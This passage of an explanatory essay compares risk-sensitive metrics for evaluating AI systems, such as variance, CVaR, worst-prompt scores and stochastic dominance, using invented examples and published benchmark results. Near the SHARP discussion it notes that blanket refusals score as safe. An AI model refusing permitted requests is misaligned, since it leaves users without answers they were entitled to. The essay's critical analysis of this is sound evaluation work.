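The problem affects most measures of variability. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compare nine of them for training systems by trial and error in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. Such a measure has to stay the same when every outcome shifts by the same amount, so it can't show how good the outcomes are. They note that most practical ones, including variance and standard deviation, aren't monotone, meaning that better outcomes can raise or lower them. Variance also performed badly because squaring exaggerates large deviations and shrinks those below 1, and the variance-based measures led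 to unstable training. A measure based on CVaR (the average over the worst outcomes) and the Gini deviation (half the average gap between two randomly chosen outcomes) were more consistent.

### Borch's objection

The insurance theorist Karl Borch raised this problem against financial theory in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Each loses 5 half of the time, and otherwise the first pays 25 and the second pays 45. Their means are 10 and 20, and their standard deviations are 15 and 25. The mean minus one standard deviation is therefore −5 for both tickets, although the second is plainly better.

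*A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves* (Borch, 1969) gives a method for constructing such cases. If someone claims that two combinations of mean and standard deviation are equally good, with one higher on both, Borch's formulas construct two lotteries with those means and standard deviations. The lotteries have the same probabilities and share one outcome, so the one whose other outcome is larger must be better. For a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 0 and a mean of 55 with a standard deviation of 15, which the value above treats as equal at k = 1/3, the formulas give systems C and A.

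Borch concluded that nobody can sensibly rank options by mean and variance. He went on teaching the method but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Johnstone and Lindley think he overreached, because his proof shows only that nobody can be indifferent between *all* pairs of options with the two given combinations of mean and variance. It leaves open whether a person could rank a set of options this way if the set contained no pairs like the lottery tickets. The correction is fair, but an evaluator can't choose the systems' score distributions, and systems that improve on a minority of prompts are common.

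Mean-variance theory predicts that people will sometimes reject a plainly better option, but *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* notes that such choices are uncommon in the data. The paper's model replaces variance with a measure based on how far outcomes fall below the average.

### Equal averages and opposite skew

A and B have the same mean, and B's standard deviation is about a third lower, so any rule based on mean and standard deviation ranks B first. But B scores 7 on one prompt in 25, while A never scores below 50.

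Which system someone should prefer depends on their attitude to risk, which economists describe with a utility function. This function assigns a value, called utility, to each outcome, and economists assume that a rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility. A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, meaning that each extra point adds less utility than the one before. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain score is the guaranteed score that the person would value equally.

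With logarithmic utility, every doubling of the score adds the same amount, so a fall from 14 to 7 is as bad as a fall from 100 to 50. The certainty equivalents are:

- A: 50^0.9 × 100^0.1 = 53.6
- B: 57^0.96 × 7^0.04 = 52.4

This chooser is risk-averse and prefers the system with the higher standard deviation.

A also wins with square-root utility, which is less risk-averse than logarithmic utility, but only by 54.2 to 54.1. The preference for A therefore depends on how steeply utility falls near the bottom of the scale. Logarithmic utility is also a problem for AI scores that can be 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one possible score of 0 would outweigh everything else about a system, and logarithmic utility can't be used on pass/fail results at all.

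Skew explains the disagreement, because variance doesn't depend on its direction. If we flip A's scores around their mean, we get a system that scores 60 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the other 10%. It has the same mean and standard deviation as A, so any rule based only on mean and variance ranks the two equally. But its certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is 50.2, which is 3.4 points lower than A's and barely above C's.

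Some risk-averse people prefer B to A, however. One example is a user who needs a score of 57 and gains nothing from points above that. To this user, A's scores of 100 are worth only 57, so A is worth 50.7 on average and B is worth 55. The user is risk-averse, because extra points stop adding value, and reasonably prefers B.

### What variance gets right at equal averages

One system has second-order dominance over another when every risk-averse person prefers it. If the two systems have the same mean score, the dominant one also has the lower variance, so ranking by variance gives the same order. To see why, consider a person whose utility for a score x between 0 and 100 is 200x − x². This person is risk-averse because their utility rises with the score, but by less and less. Their average utility is 200m − (m² + σ²), where m is the mean score and σ² the variance, so when the means are equal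 they prefer the system with the lower variance. A system that every risk-averse person prefers must therefore be the one with the lower variance.

The reverse doesn't hold. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, show that when two options have the same mean, some risk-averse people can still prefer the one with the higher variance. Variance can rank any two systems with equal means, but risk-averse people all agree on only some of those pairs, and A and B are not one of them. An evaluator who picks B for its lower standard deviation has therefore decided a question on which risk-averse users differ, without asking which kind of user the system is for.

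A and C are a different case because their means differ. Everyone who prefers higher scores would choose A over C, but penalizing standard deviation can still rank C above A.

### When the mean and variance are enough

Rothschild and Stiglitz also show that for any risk-averse utility function that isn't quadratic, there are distributions with equal means that variance ranks in the wrong order. To avoid this, an evaluator needs to restrict either the utility function or the distributions.

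A quadratic utility function has the form 2ax − x², and its average depends only on the mean and variance, a fact used in the proof above. Economists usually dismiss it because utility falls once x passes a, so extra money would make a person worse off. Johnstone and Lindley describe how the economist David Baron answered Borch in 1977 by pointing out that Borch's counterexamples always include an outcome above a, and that they disappear if no such outcome is possible.

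That restriction is a problem in finance, where large gains matter, but not for AI scores, which have a maximum. Setting a to 100 or more keeps utility rising over the whole scale. At a = 100, the certainty equivalents are 52.6 for A, 53.9 for B and 50 for C, so A now correctly ranks above C. The first failure therefore comes from how the evaluator combines the mean and standard deviation, and a different formula using the same two numbers can avoid it.

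The preference for B remains because, under quadratic utility, risk aversion rises with the score. The standard measure of risk aversion, which divides how fast utility bends by how fast it rises, equals 1/(a − x) here. At a = 100, someone whose system scores around 90 is nine times as averse to a gamble of a few points as someone whose system scores around 10. This is odd, because most people who worry about bad answers worry more at the bottom of the scale.

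The other route is to restrict the distributions. Mean and variance are enough if all the systems have distributions of the same shape, so that each is a shifted and stretched copy of the others. Statisticians call such a set a location-scale family. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the best-known example. With normal outcomes and a utility function of 1 − exp(−κx), whose risk aversion κ is the same everywhere, the certainty equivalent is exactly

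mean − κ × variance / 2

So the variance penalty that evaluators often apply by habit does have a justification, and κ gives its size a meaning.

A metric that combines the mean and standard deviation can still rank the better system lower. Scores spread evenly between 50 and 60 have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Scores spread evenly between 50 and 100 have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 14.4. The two distributions have the same shape, and the second is clearly better because it is at least as high at every percentile, but subtracting k standard deviations from the mean ranks it lower once k exceeds about 1.73. This particular mistake can't happen with normal distributions, because when two of them have different standard deviations, neither is higher at every percentile.

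AI scores often aren't normally distributed. Benchmark scores have a maximum, but a normal distribution has no upper limit. If scores with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 were normal, about 31% of them would be above the maximum of 1. Johnstone and Lindley also point out that choosing at random between two normal distributions generally produces one that isn't normal. A benchmark that combines easy and hard tasks produces this kind of mixture, as does a model that interprets some templates correctly and others incorrectly.

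### Markowitz's defence

In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, Markowitz (2014) argues that normal outcomes or quadratic utility are each sufficient to justify mean–variance analysis, but neither is necessary. In his view, the analysis is justified if a careful choice based on mean and variance comes close to maximising expected utility for many kinds of risk-averse people. He calls it a common mistake to say that one of the two conditions is required, and Nitsure and colleagues say this in their work on language models.

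The approximation he favours is

expected utility ≈ U(m) + ½U″(m) × variance

where U is the utility function, m the mean and U″ the second derivative, which measures how sharply utility bends. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, says it works when the distribution is not "too spread out". He describes tests that he and Haim Levy published in 1979, which compared the true expected utility of historical returns with a mean–variance approximation. For logarithmic utility, the correlations were:

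| Returns | Number of distributions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, investment companies | 149 | 0.997 |
| Annual, portfolios of five or six stocks | 19 | 0.998 |
| Monthly, single stocks | 97 | 0.995 |
| Annual, single stocks | 97 | 0.880 |

The approximation was weakest for single stocks held for a year, whose returns vary most. Holding even a few stocks together made it accurate enough. It also worked in some extreme historical cases, including the German and Japanese stock markets of the twentieth century. Markowitz acknowledges that it fails for some portfolios, such as those built with a lot of borrowed money.

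Later work on investment supports the same conclusion. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* found that portfolios chosen by mean–variance and by expected logarithmic utility were often virtually identical. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, derives the mean–variance portfolio without assuming normal returns or quadratic utility. He also finds that correcting for skew hardly changes the mix of investments.

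The approximation did much worse for very risk-averse investors. With the utility function −exp(−10(1 + R)), where R is the return, the correlation for investment companies fell to 0.447. Levy and Markowitz dismissed this investor as pathological for preferring a certain 10% return to an even chance of a zero return or an unlimited one. I don't think that objection applies to AI. Gains are limited on a scale that stops at 100, and a hospital might gain very little from answers that are better than adequate but lose a great deal from a dangerous one.

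### Testing the defence on A and B

For logarithmic utility, the approximation becomes ln(m) − variance/(2m²). Adding a skew term, the average cubed deviation divided by 3m³, improves the approximation. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) describe a literature that approximates expected utility with such higher moments, which are averages of higher powers of the deviations. The average cubed deviation is +9,000 for A and −4,416 for B. The table converts the results to certainty equivalents.

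| System | Mean and variance | With skew added | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.0 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| B | 54.1 | 53.7 | 52.4 |

Markowitz's formula ranks the systems in the wrong order. Its figure is 0.6 points too low for A and 1.7 points too high for B. Adding the skew term corrects the order, but B's figure is still 1.3 points too high.

Whether variance ranks the systems wrongly depends on how widely the scores vary. If we halve every deviation from the mean, A scores 52.5 or 77.5 and B scores 56 or 31, with the same probabilities as before. The exact certainty equivalents become 54.6 for A and 54.7 for B, so the logarithmic chooser now prefers B and variance ranks the two correctly. Markowitz's condition is therefore less strict than it sounds, at least for this utility function, since a score of 31 is still far below the average of 55.

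Some AI results easily meet this condition. For example, the scores of Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's embedding models usually varied by only a few percent across instructions, so mean and variance should approximate a moderately risk-averse user's preferences very well. The condition fails for results on single prompts, which often switch between right and wrong. Such a result is more like the return on a single stock than on a fund, because it isn't averaged with others. The condition also fails for behaviour such as the insider trading in Henselmans and Prinzhorn's study, where rewording had very large effects.

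Markowitz also says that critics who propose another measure of risk should either reject expected utility openly or show that the new measure approximates it better than variance does. The same standard could reasonably apply to alternative measures in AI evaluation, for the skewed distributions their supporters have in mind.

### The Combined Performance Score

A metric can penalise good results without using variance at all. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest different metrics for different purposes. A developer who will use one fixed template should look at the best score, and should confirm it on fresh examples in case the template won by luck. The company that makes the model should report the average. For a platform with many uses, or a chatbot whose users see the prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues propose the Combined Performance Score:

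CPS = (1 − best + average) × best

The first factor, called saturation, is highest when the best score is close to the average. The aim is to reward systems that are both capable and steady.

If nine of ten wordings score 0.5 and the tenth scores 0.8, the average is 0.53 and the CPS is 0.73 × 0.8 = 0.584. If the tenth wording's score then rises to a perfect 1.0, the average rises to 0.55, but the CPS falls to 0.55 × 1.0 = 0.55, even though no wording has become worse.

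Rearranging the formula shows why:

CPS = average + (best − average) × (1 − best)

The CPS is the average score plus a bonus that shrinks to zero as the best wording approaches a perfect score. In this example, the CPS peaks when the tenth wording scores about 0.81, and raising that score further lowers the CPS.

The rearranged formula also shows that CPS can rank a less steady system above a steadier one with the same average, even though the metric is meant to do the opposite. A system that scores 0.5 on every wording gets no bonus, so its CPS is 0.50. One that averages 0.5 with a best score of 0.75 has a CPS of 0.5625.

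These effects can be large for real models. On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a best score of 0.74 and an average of only 0.17 across paraphrases, which gives a CPS of about 0.32. The benchmark had around 240 valid paraphrases per task, so if Falcon had been perfect on its best one and unchanged on the others, its average would have stayed near 0.17, but its CPS would have dropped to about 0.17. Unlike CPS, the best score and the average can't fall when a result improves, and neither can a weighted average of the two.

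### Uses for variance

Variance is the right measure when a deviation in either direction is a problem. Suppose a company uses a language model to grade essays, and the grade changes with the wording of the grading instructions. A grade that is too high is as much an error as one that is too low, so the variance across wordings measures the defect directly.

Standard deviation is also useful for finding instability before deciding whether the instability is good or bad. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each model's score with the original instruction lay from its average over all paraphrases. With the original instruction, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average on seven of ten tasks, while Flan-T5-XXL scored 3.8 standard deviations below its average on one task. Both results show that the original instruction wasn't typical, regardless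 of which model it favoured.

Finally, variance determines how precisely an evaluator can estimate an average. Reducing the standard error of the mean to one point takes 225 independent prompts for A and 96 for B, regardless of the direction of the skew. But the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation first, which is difficult for a left-skewed system. In a trial of 20 prompts, B has a 44% chance of never failing, which would make its estimated standard deviation zero.

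## Which metrics look only at the bad outcomes?

If risk is measured by standard deviation, an unusually good result makes a system look riskier. Several other metrics are designed to avoid this by using only the low scores. The table applies them to the three invented systems from the previous section. A scores 50 on 90% of prompts and 100 on the rest, B scores 57 on 96% and 7 on the rest, and C always scores 50.

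| Metric | A | B | C | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 50 | 7 | 50 | A |
| 5% quantile | 50 | 57 | 50 | B |
| Share of prompts scoring below 50 | 0% | 4% | 0% | A |
| Share of prompts scoring below 55 | 90% | 4% | 100% | B |
| Semivariance | 22.5 | 92.2 | 0 | A |
| Absolute semideviation | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 50 | 37 | 50 | A |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 50 | 53 | 50 | B |

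A and B have the same mean, and each does better on four of the eight rows. An evaluator who looks only at bad outcomes therefore still has to decide which ones matter and how much.

### The worst prompt

The simplest lower-tail metric is the minimum of the n scores:

worst score = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

The worst score suits cases where a single failure is intolerable, or where someone might deliberately look for the worst wording. But it doesn't measure how common the failure is, so B's worst score would still be 7 even if B failed on only one prompt in a million.

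Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, proposed using a model's worst score to measure the lower bound of its performance. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, uses a small set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answer with its own answer to the request and estimated the probability that the model's was better, so a score of 50 means equal quality. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, average and highest scores across the original and its ten paraphrases, and averaged each of these over all requests.

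| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 19.1 |

These models are long out of date, but the comparison between metrics is still useful. Mistral 7B ranks fourth by average score and last by worst score. Cao and colleagues conclude from the standard deviations that larger models are no more robust, but on the metric they prefer, the worst score, the largest Llama and the larger Gemma score about twice as high as the smaller models in their families. The 2B Gemma model has the smallest standard deviation mostly because its scores are low.

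The "worst" column describes a very unlucky user who picks the worst of eleven wordings for every request. Some of the gap between the worst score and the average may also be noise. If a model's answers or the judge's ratings vary from run to run, the lowest of eleven scores will be below the average even when the wording has no effect.

The worst score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries, since an extra wording can lower it but never raise it. For Llama 2 70B, the worst score averaged 29.2 with one wording, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough, although the last one still lowered the score by about half a point. Worst scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings, and preferably the same wordings.

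Cao and colleagues found almost no request for which all seven models had the same worst wording, so developers can't simply warn users about wordings that fail on every model. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on 2% of requests and the two Gemma models on 13%. If the worst wordings were random, these figures would be 0.8% and 9%, so even related models agreed only a little more often than chance. The seven models' rankings of all eleven wordings also agreed only a little more than chance, with an average Kendall's W of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for seven random rankings. Either each model has trouble with different wordings or much of the variation is noise.

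The models couldn't reliably identify the wordings they handled badly either. When shown the best and worst wording of a request, Llama 2 70B picked the better one 59% of the time, and the other three models in this test did no better than chance.

### Low quantiles and failure rates

A quantile depends less on the number of prompts than the worst score does. The α quantile is

q(α) = the lowest score x for which P(score ≤ x) ≥ α

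Banks call this statistic value at risk. Its weakness is that it shows where the tail begins but not how bad the tail is. B's 5% quantile is 57 because only 4% of its scores are lower, and it would still be 57 if B scored 0 on the prompts behind those lower scores. At the 4% level, the quantile drops to 7, so a small change in the level can reverse the comparison with A.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, when most people would want to know the typical loss in those cases. For scores, the 5% quantile is likewise the best result within the worst 5%.

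The threshold failure rate reverses the calculation. The evaluator fixes a score t and reports the share of prompts below it:

failure rate = P(score < t)

The failure rate is easy to explain and works well when the threshold has a practical meaning, such as the lowest mark at which a translation is usable without editing. But a score just below the threshold counts the same as a score of 0, so a developer can cut the failure rate by improving near misses and leaving the worst answers alone. A small change in the threshold can also change the result greatly. With t at 50, A never fails, but with t at 55 it fails on 90% of prompts.

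### Semivariance and absolute semideviation

Semivariance is variance with the good half removed. If m is the mean score,

semivariance = average of (m − x)² over all prompts, with scores above m counted as 0

Absolute semideviation leaves out the squaring:

absolute semideviation = average of (m − x) over all prompts, with scores above m counted as 0

A falls 5 points short of its mean on 90% of prompts, and B falls 48 points short on 4%.

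| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Semivariance | 0.90 × 5² = 22.5 | 0.04 × 48² = 92.2 |
| Absolute semideviation | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.04 × 48 = 1.9 |

Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than many small ones, so semivariance favours A and absolute semideviation favours B.

Deviations above the mean always balance deviations below it, so absolute semideviation is exactly half the average distance of all scores from the mean. It is therefore the same for a system with a few very bad scores and for its mirror image with a few very good ones. For example, A from the previous section and its mirror image, which scores 60 or 10, both have an absolute semideviation of 4.5. But A's semivariance is 22.5 and its mirror image's is 202.5, so only semivariance is a useful downside measure.

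Both measures can still penalise good results, because they measure shortfalls from the mean and a good result raises the mean. C scores a perfect 0 on both, although A is never worse than C. The problem is milder than with standard deviation, however. Suppose an evaluator uses

value = mean − k × absolute semideviation

and a system that always scores the same then gains g points on a share p of prompts. The mean rises by pg and the absolute semideviation rises from 0 to p(1−p)g, so the value changes by

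pg × (1 − k(1−p))

This is positive for every p as long as k is at most 1. The same limit works for the semi-standard deviation, the square root of semivariance, and it holds for improvements to any system. As the previous section showed, standard deviation has no such safe weight. Another solution is to measure shortfalls from a fixed target score, which doesn't change when the system improves.

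### CVaR

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score within the worst stated share of outcomes. To find it at the 10% level for 1,000 scores, an evaluator sorts them and averages the lowest 100. The general formula averages all the quantiles up to the level α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(u) du

B's worst 10% of prompts consists of the 4% that score 7 and another 6% that score 57, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 7 + 0.06 × 57)/0.10 = 37. At any level α of 4% or more, B's CVaR is 57 − 2/α. A's CVaR is 50 at every level up to 90%.

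| Share of worst prompts included | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50 | 7 |
| 5% | 50 | 17 |
| 10% | 50 | 37 |
| 28.6% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 53 |
| 90% | 50 | 54.8 |
| 100% | 55 | 55 |

The preference flips when the tail includes about the worst 29% of prompts. The scores can't determine which side of 29% is right, because that depends on how much a rare disaster matters compared with frequent mediocre results. An evaluator who reports CVaR at a single level has made that choice for the reader. CVaR at 100% is the mean, and it approaches the worst score as the level approaches zero, so the possible choices range from risk neutrality to extreme caution.

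Tied scores cause trouble for a common shortcut, which defines CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the quantile. Chan and colleagues define it this way. The shortcut is fine for continuous distributions. But B's 5% quantile is 57, and every score B gets is at or below 57, so the shortcut gives 55, which is simply B's mean. The correct figure is 17. Acerbi and Tasche's formula subtracts the surplus:

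CVaR(α) = (1/α) × [ E(x; x ≤ q) − q × (P(x ≤ q) − α) ]

where q is the α quantile and E(x; x ≤ q) is the sum of the scores at or below q, each multiplied by its probability. For B this is (55 − 57 × 0.95)/0.05 = 17. AI scores often have many ties, so evaluators should use the full formula or sort the scores and count.

CVaR isn't much use on single pass/fail results because, like variance, it then depends only on accuracy. If the error rate is at least α, CVaR is 0, and otherwise it is 1 − (error rate)/α. At the 10% level, systems with accuracies of 60% and 90% both have a CVaR of 0. The metric needs graded scores, or pass rates averaged over several wordings or runs.

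### Coherence

Economists often prefer CVaR to a quantile because it is coherent. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, introduced the term for measures with four desirable properties. For AI scores, where a higher risk figure is worse, they amount to this:

- If one system never scores lower than another, it isn't riskier.
- Adding the same number of points to every score lowers the risk by that number.
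- Doubling every score doubles the size of the risk figure, so a change of units makes no real difference.
- When two scores are added together, the risk of the total is no greater than the sum of the separate risks.

We turn CVaR or a quantile into a risk measure by reversing its sign. CVaR then has all four properties, but a quantile lacks the last one, subadditivity.

Suppose B writes the first half of every report and another system with the same score distribution writes the second half. The two systems never fail on the same report, and each report's score is the average of its two halves. Then 8% of reports score 32, the average of 7 and 57, and the rest score 57. Failures are twice as common as when B works alone, but each one loses half as many points.

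| | One system alone | Work shared between two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55 | 55 |
| 5% quantile | 57 | 32 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 17 | 32 |

Sharing the work looks much riskier than giving all of it to either system when measured by the quantile, but safer when measured by CVaR. David Heath warned banks about this effect in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, saying that value at risk can discourage diversification.

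Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that this mistake can't happen with CVaR. In the 5% of reports with the lowest combined scores, B's halves average at least 17, because B's lowest 5% of scores average 17 and no other 5% can average less. The same holds for the other system's halves, so the combined scores must also average at least 17.

Acerbi and Tasche consider subadditivity so basic that they refuse to call value at risk a measure of risk. Their position is easier to accept for a bank, which adds up the profits and losses of its branches, than for an evaluator, who may never add two systems' scores. In AI evaluation, a more serious fault of the quantile is that it doesn't reflect how bad the worst answers are. Coherence doesn't determine which level to use, since the mean and the worst score are both coherent. So is the mean minus one semi-standard deviation, according to a result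 that Luo and colleagues cite.

Quantiles do have the advantage of needing only an order from worse to better. Suppose judges grade answers as poor, fair or good, and the evaluator scores these grades 0, 1 and 2. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 10 would leave the same answers at each quantile but could change which system has the higher CVaR.

### CVaR applied to harmful answers

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Higher scores are worse here. Three judge models rated every answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. SHARP combines the four ratings h₁ to h₄ into a single risk score:

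L = −[ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln(1 − h₄)]

The logarithms give severe problems much more weight. Four ratings of 0.1 produce an L of 0.42, while one rating of 0.9 and three of 0 produce an L of 2.30. The main metric is the average of L over each model's worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts.

| Model | Mean risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
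| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Abhishek and colleagues' table doesn't support their argument that averages hide large differences in the tail. The models rank in the same order by mean and by CVaR, except for one neighbouring pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose confidence intervals for CVaR overlap.

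No pair of models in the table supports the paper's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its average risk is at least 2.8 times as high. The paper's example of a "decision flip" is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, which rank seventh and eighth by both metrics, and the paper's test couldn't distinguish their CVaRs.

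The paper describes the gaps between models as much wider for CVaR than for the mean. That is true in absolute terms because all the CVaR figures are larger, but the ratio between the riskiest and safest models is smaller for CVaR (about 5) than for the mean (about 14).

The units themselves are questionable. Abhishek and colleagues call their scores "ordinally meaningful", which would mean that only the order can be trusted, yet CVaR is an average and depends on the distances between scores. They also report CVaR for the combined harm score before taking the logarithm. The logarithm doesn't change the order of any model's prompts, so the worst 5% are the same prompts on both scales. But without it, Qwen3 comes out slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of slightly riskier. Both differences are tiny, but they show that the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

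The tail figures are more useful for describing a model than for ranking it. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of the total risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, and about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's remaining problems are therefore concentrated in a few prompts, which its developer could examine one by one. SHARP can also divide the tail by type of harm, because L is a sum. Bias made up 44% of the tail risk for Llama 3.3 70B, while factual unreliability was the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%.

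Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models they judged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated safest by a wide margin. Leaving out either of these judges changed the order of only 3 of the 55 pairs of models, which is reassuring about the ranking as a whole. Ratings from judges that were not also being evaluated would be better evidence, and the study had no human ratings to check the judges against.

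Refusals are a bigger problem for anyone choosing a model. SHARP gives a refusal a low risk score because it contains little bias and few factual errors. SHARP doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every prompt could look very safe. For a user who needed an answer, a refusal would be among the worst outcomes.

### The objection that ordinary use matters too

CVaR at the 10% level leaves out the scores on the other 90% of prompts. A and C have the same CVaR at every level up to 90%, although A is plainly the better system. A system that always scored 51 would beat A on the worst score, the 5% quantile and CVaR at those levels, even though its mean is four points lower.

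The trade-off appeared in real models when Cao and colleagues tried to improve the worst score. They combined each Llama model's word predictions across all eleven paraphrases of a request, so that every paraphrase led to the same answer.

| Model | Worst score before | Average before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4 | 19.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8 | 24.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.4 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

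The worst scores rose dramatically because the method removed all variation between paraphrases, but Llama 2 13B's average score fell by nearly seven points. Readers who saw only the worst scores would have considered the method a success.

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, raise a related worry about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They study CVaR as a training objective, where a developer minimises the average error on the worst cases in place of the average over all cases. If s is the share of cases in the tail, their result takes the form

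CVaR of the error = average error + (1 − s) × (average error in the tail − average error elsewhere)

The error elsewhere has a minus sign in the formula, but it cancels out because the first term, the average error, already includes (1 − s) times the error elsewhere. Training on CVaR therefore gives a developer no reason to make ordinary cases worse or to protect them. This is a weaker result than Verma and colleagues' conclusion that improving calibration in the tail worsens it in ordinary cases.

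In Verma and colleagues' simulation of a rare disease, training on CVaR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.1% to 7.5% for patients with the disease, and from 6.4% to 3.7% for the whole population, so the simulation doesn't show overall harm. They also expect average calibration to improve. Reporting CVaR doesn't change a model the way training on it does, although developers may well start optimising the number once customers ask for it.

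One reply to the objection is to report the mean and a tail metric together. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting all of their measures of spread and tail risk, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance weren't always the most reliable. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a limit on CVaR to rule out models with unacceptable tail performance, then using other criteria to choose among the rest.

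An evaluator who needs a single number can use a weighted average:

value = (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR

The score (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR can't fall when a result improves, as long as w is between 0 and 1. It equals the mean minus w times the gap between the mean and CVaR. If w is greater than 1, the penalty is larger than the gap and the mean gets a negative weight, so improving a good result would lower the score.

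With CVaR at the 10% level, the pair of figures is 55 and 50 for A, 55 and 37 for B, and 50 and 50 for C. A is at least as good as the others on both figures, so it ranks first or ties for first at every weight. At the 50% level, B's pair becomes 55 and 53, and B ranks first at every weight above zero.

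## Can one system be better for every risk-averse user?

So far, the choice between A and B has depended on which tail level, threshold or utility function someone picks. Sometimes one system is at least as good as the other whichever they pick. Economists call this stochastic dominance. First-order dominance applies to everyone who prefers higher scores, and second-order dominance only to those who are also risk-averse.

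### First-order dominance

The cumulative distribution function, F(t), is the share of prompts on which a system scores t or less, so lower values are better. One system has first-order dominance over another if its F(t) is no higher at any t, or equivalently if its quantiles are at least as high at every level. When both systems have the same number of scores, an evaluator can check this by sorting each list from worst to best and comparing the scores at each position.

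| Position, worst to best | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4% | 50 | 7 | A |
| Next 86% | 50 | 57 | B |
| Last 10% | 100 | 57 | A |

A dominates C, which scores 50 at every position, but A and B each lead somewhere, so neither dominates the other.

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, state that one system dominates another in the first order exactly when its average utility is at least as high for every increasing utility function. To see why, take a user who gains one unit if the score exceeds t and nothing otherwise. This user's average utility is 1 − F(t), so they prefer the system with the lower F at t. Any increasing utility function is a sum of such steps, or very close to one, so a system that does at least as well on every step does at least as well for every user with such a function. The argument uses only the order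 of the scores, so first-order dominance still holds after any rescaling that preserves that order.

### Second-order dominance

A risk-averse user will give up some points on good prompts to gain at least as many on bad ones. Second-order dominance allows this trade but not the opposite one. The calculation adds up the quantiles from the worst end:

Q(p) = ∫₀^p q(u) du

The integrated quantile, Q(p), equals p times the CVaR at level p. One system dominates another in the second order if its Q(p) is at least as high at every p.

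Suppose a developer updates a system and tests both versions on the same five prompts.

| | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| New scores | 50 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Old running total | 20 | 80 | 150 | 230 | 320 |
| New running total | 50 | 105 | 175 | 255 | 345 |

The new version is behind at the second position, so it does not have first-order dominance. But its running total is ahead at every position, so it has second-order dominance and every risk-averse user should prefer it.

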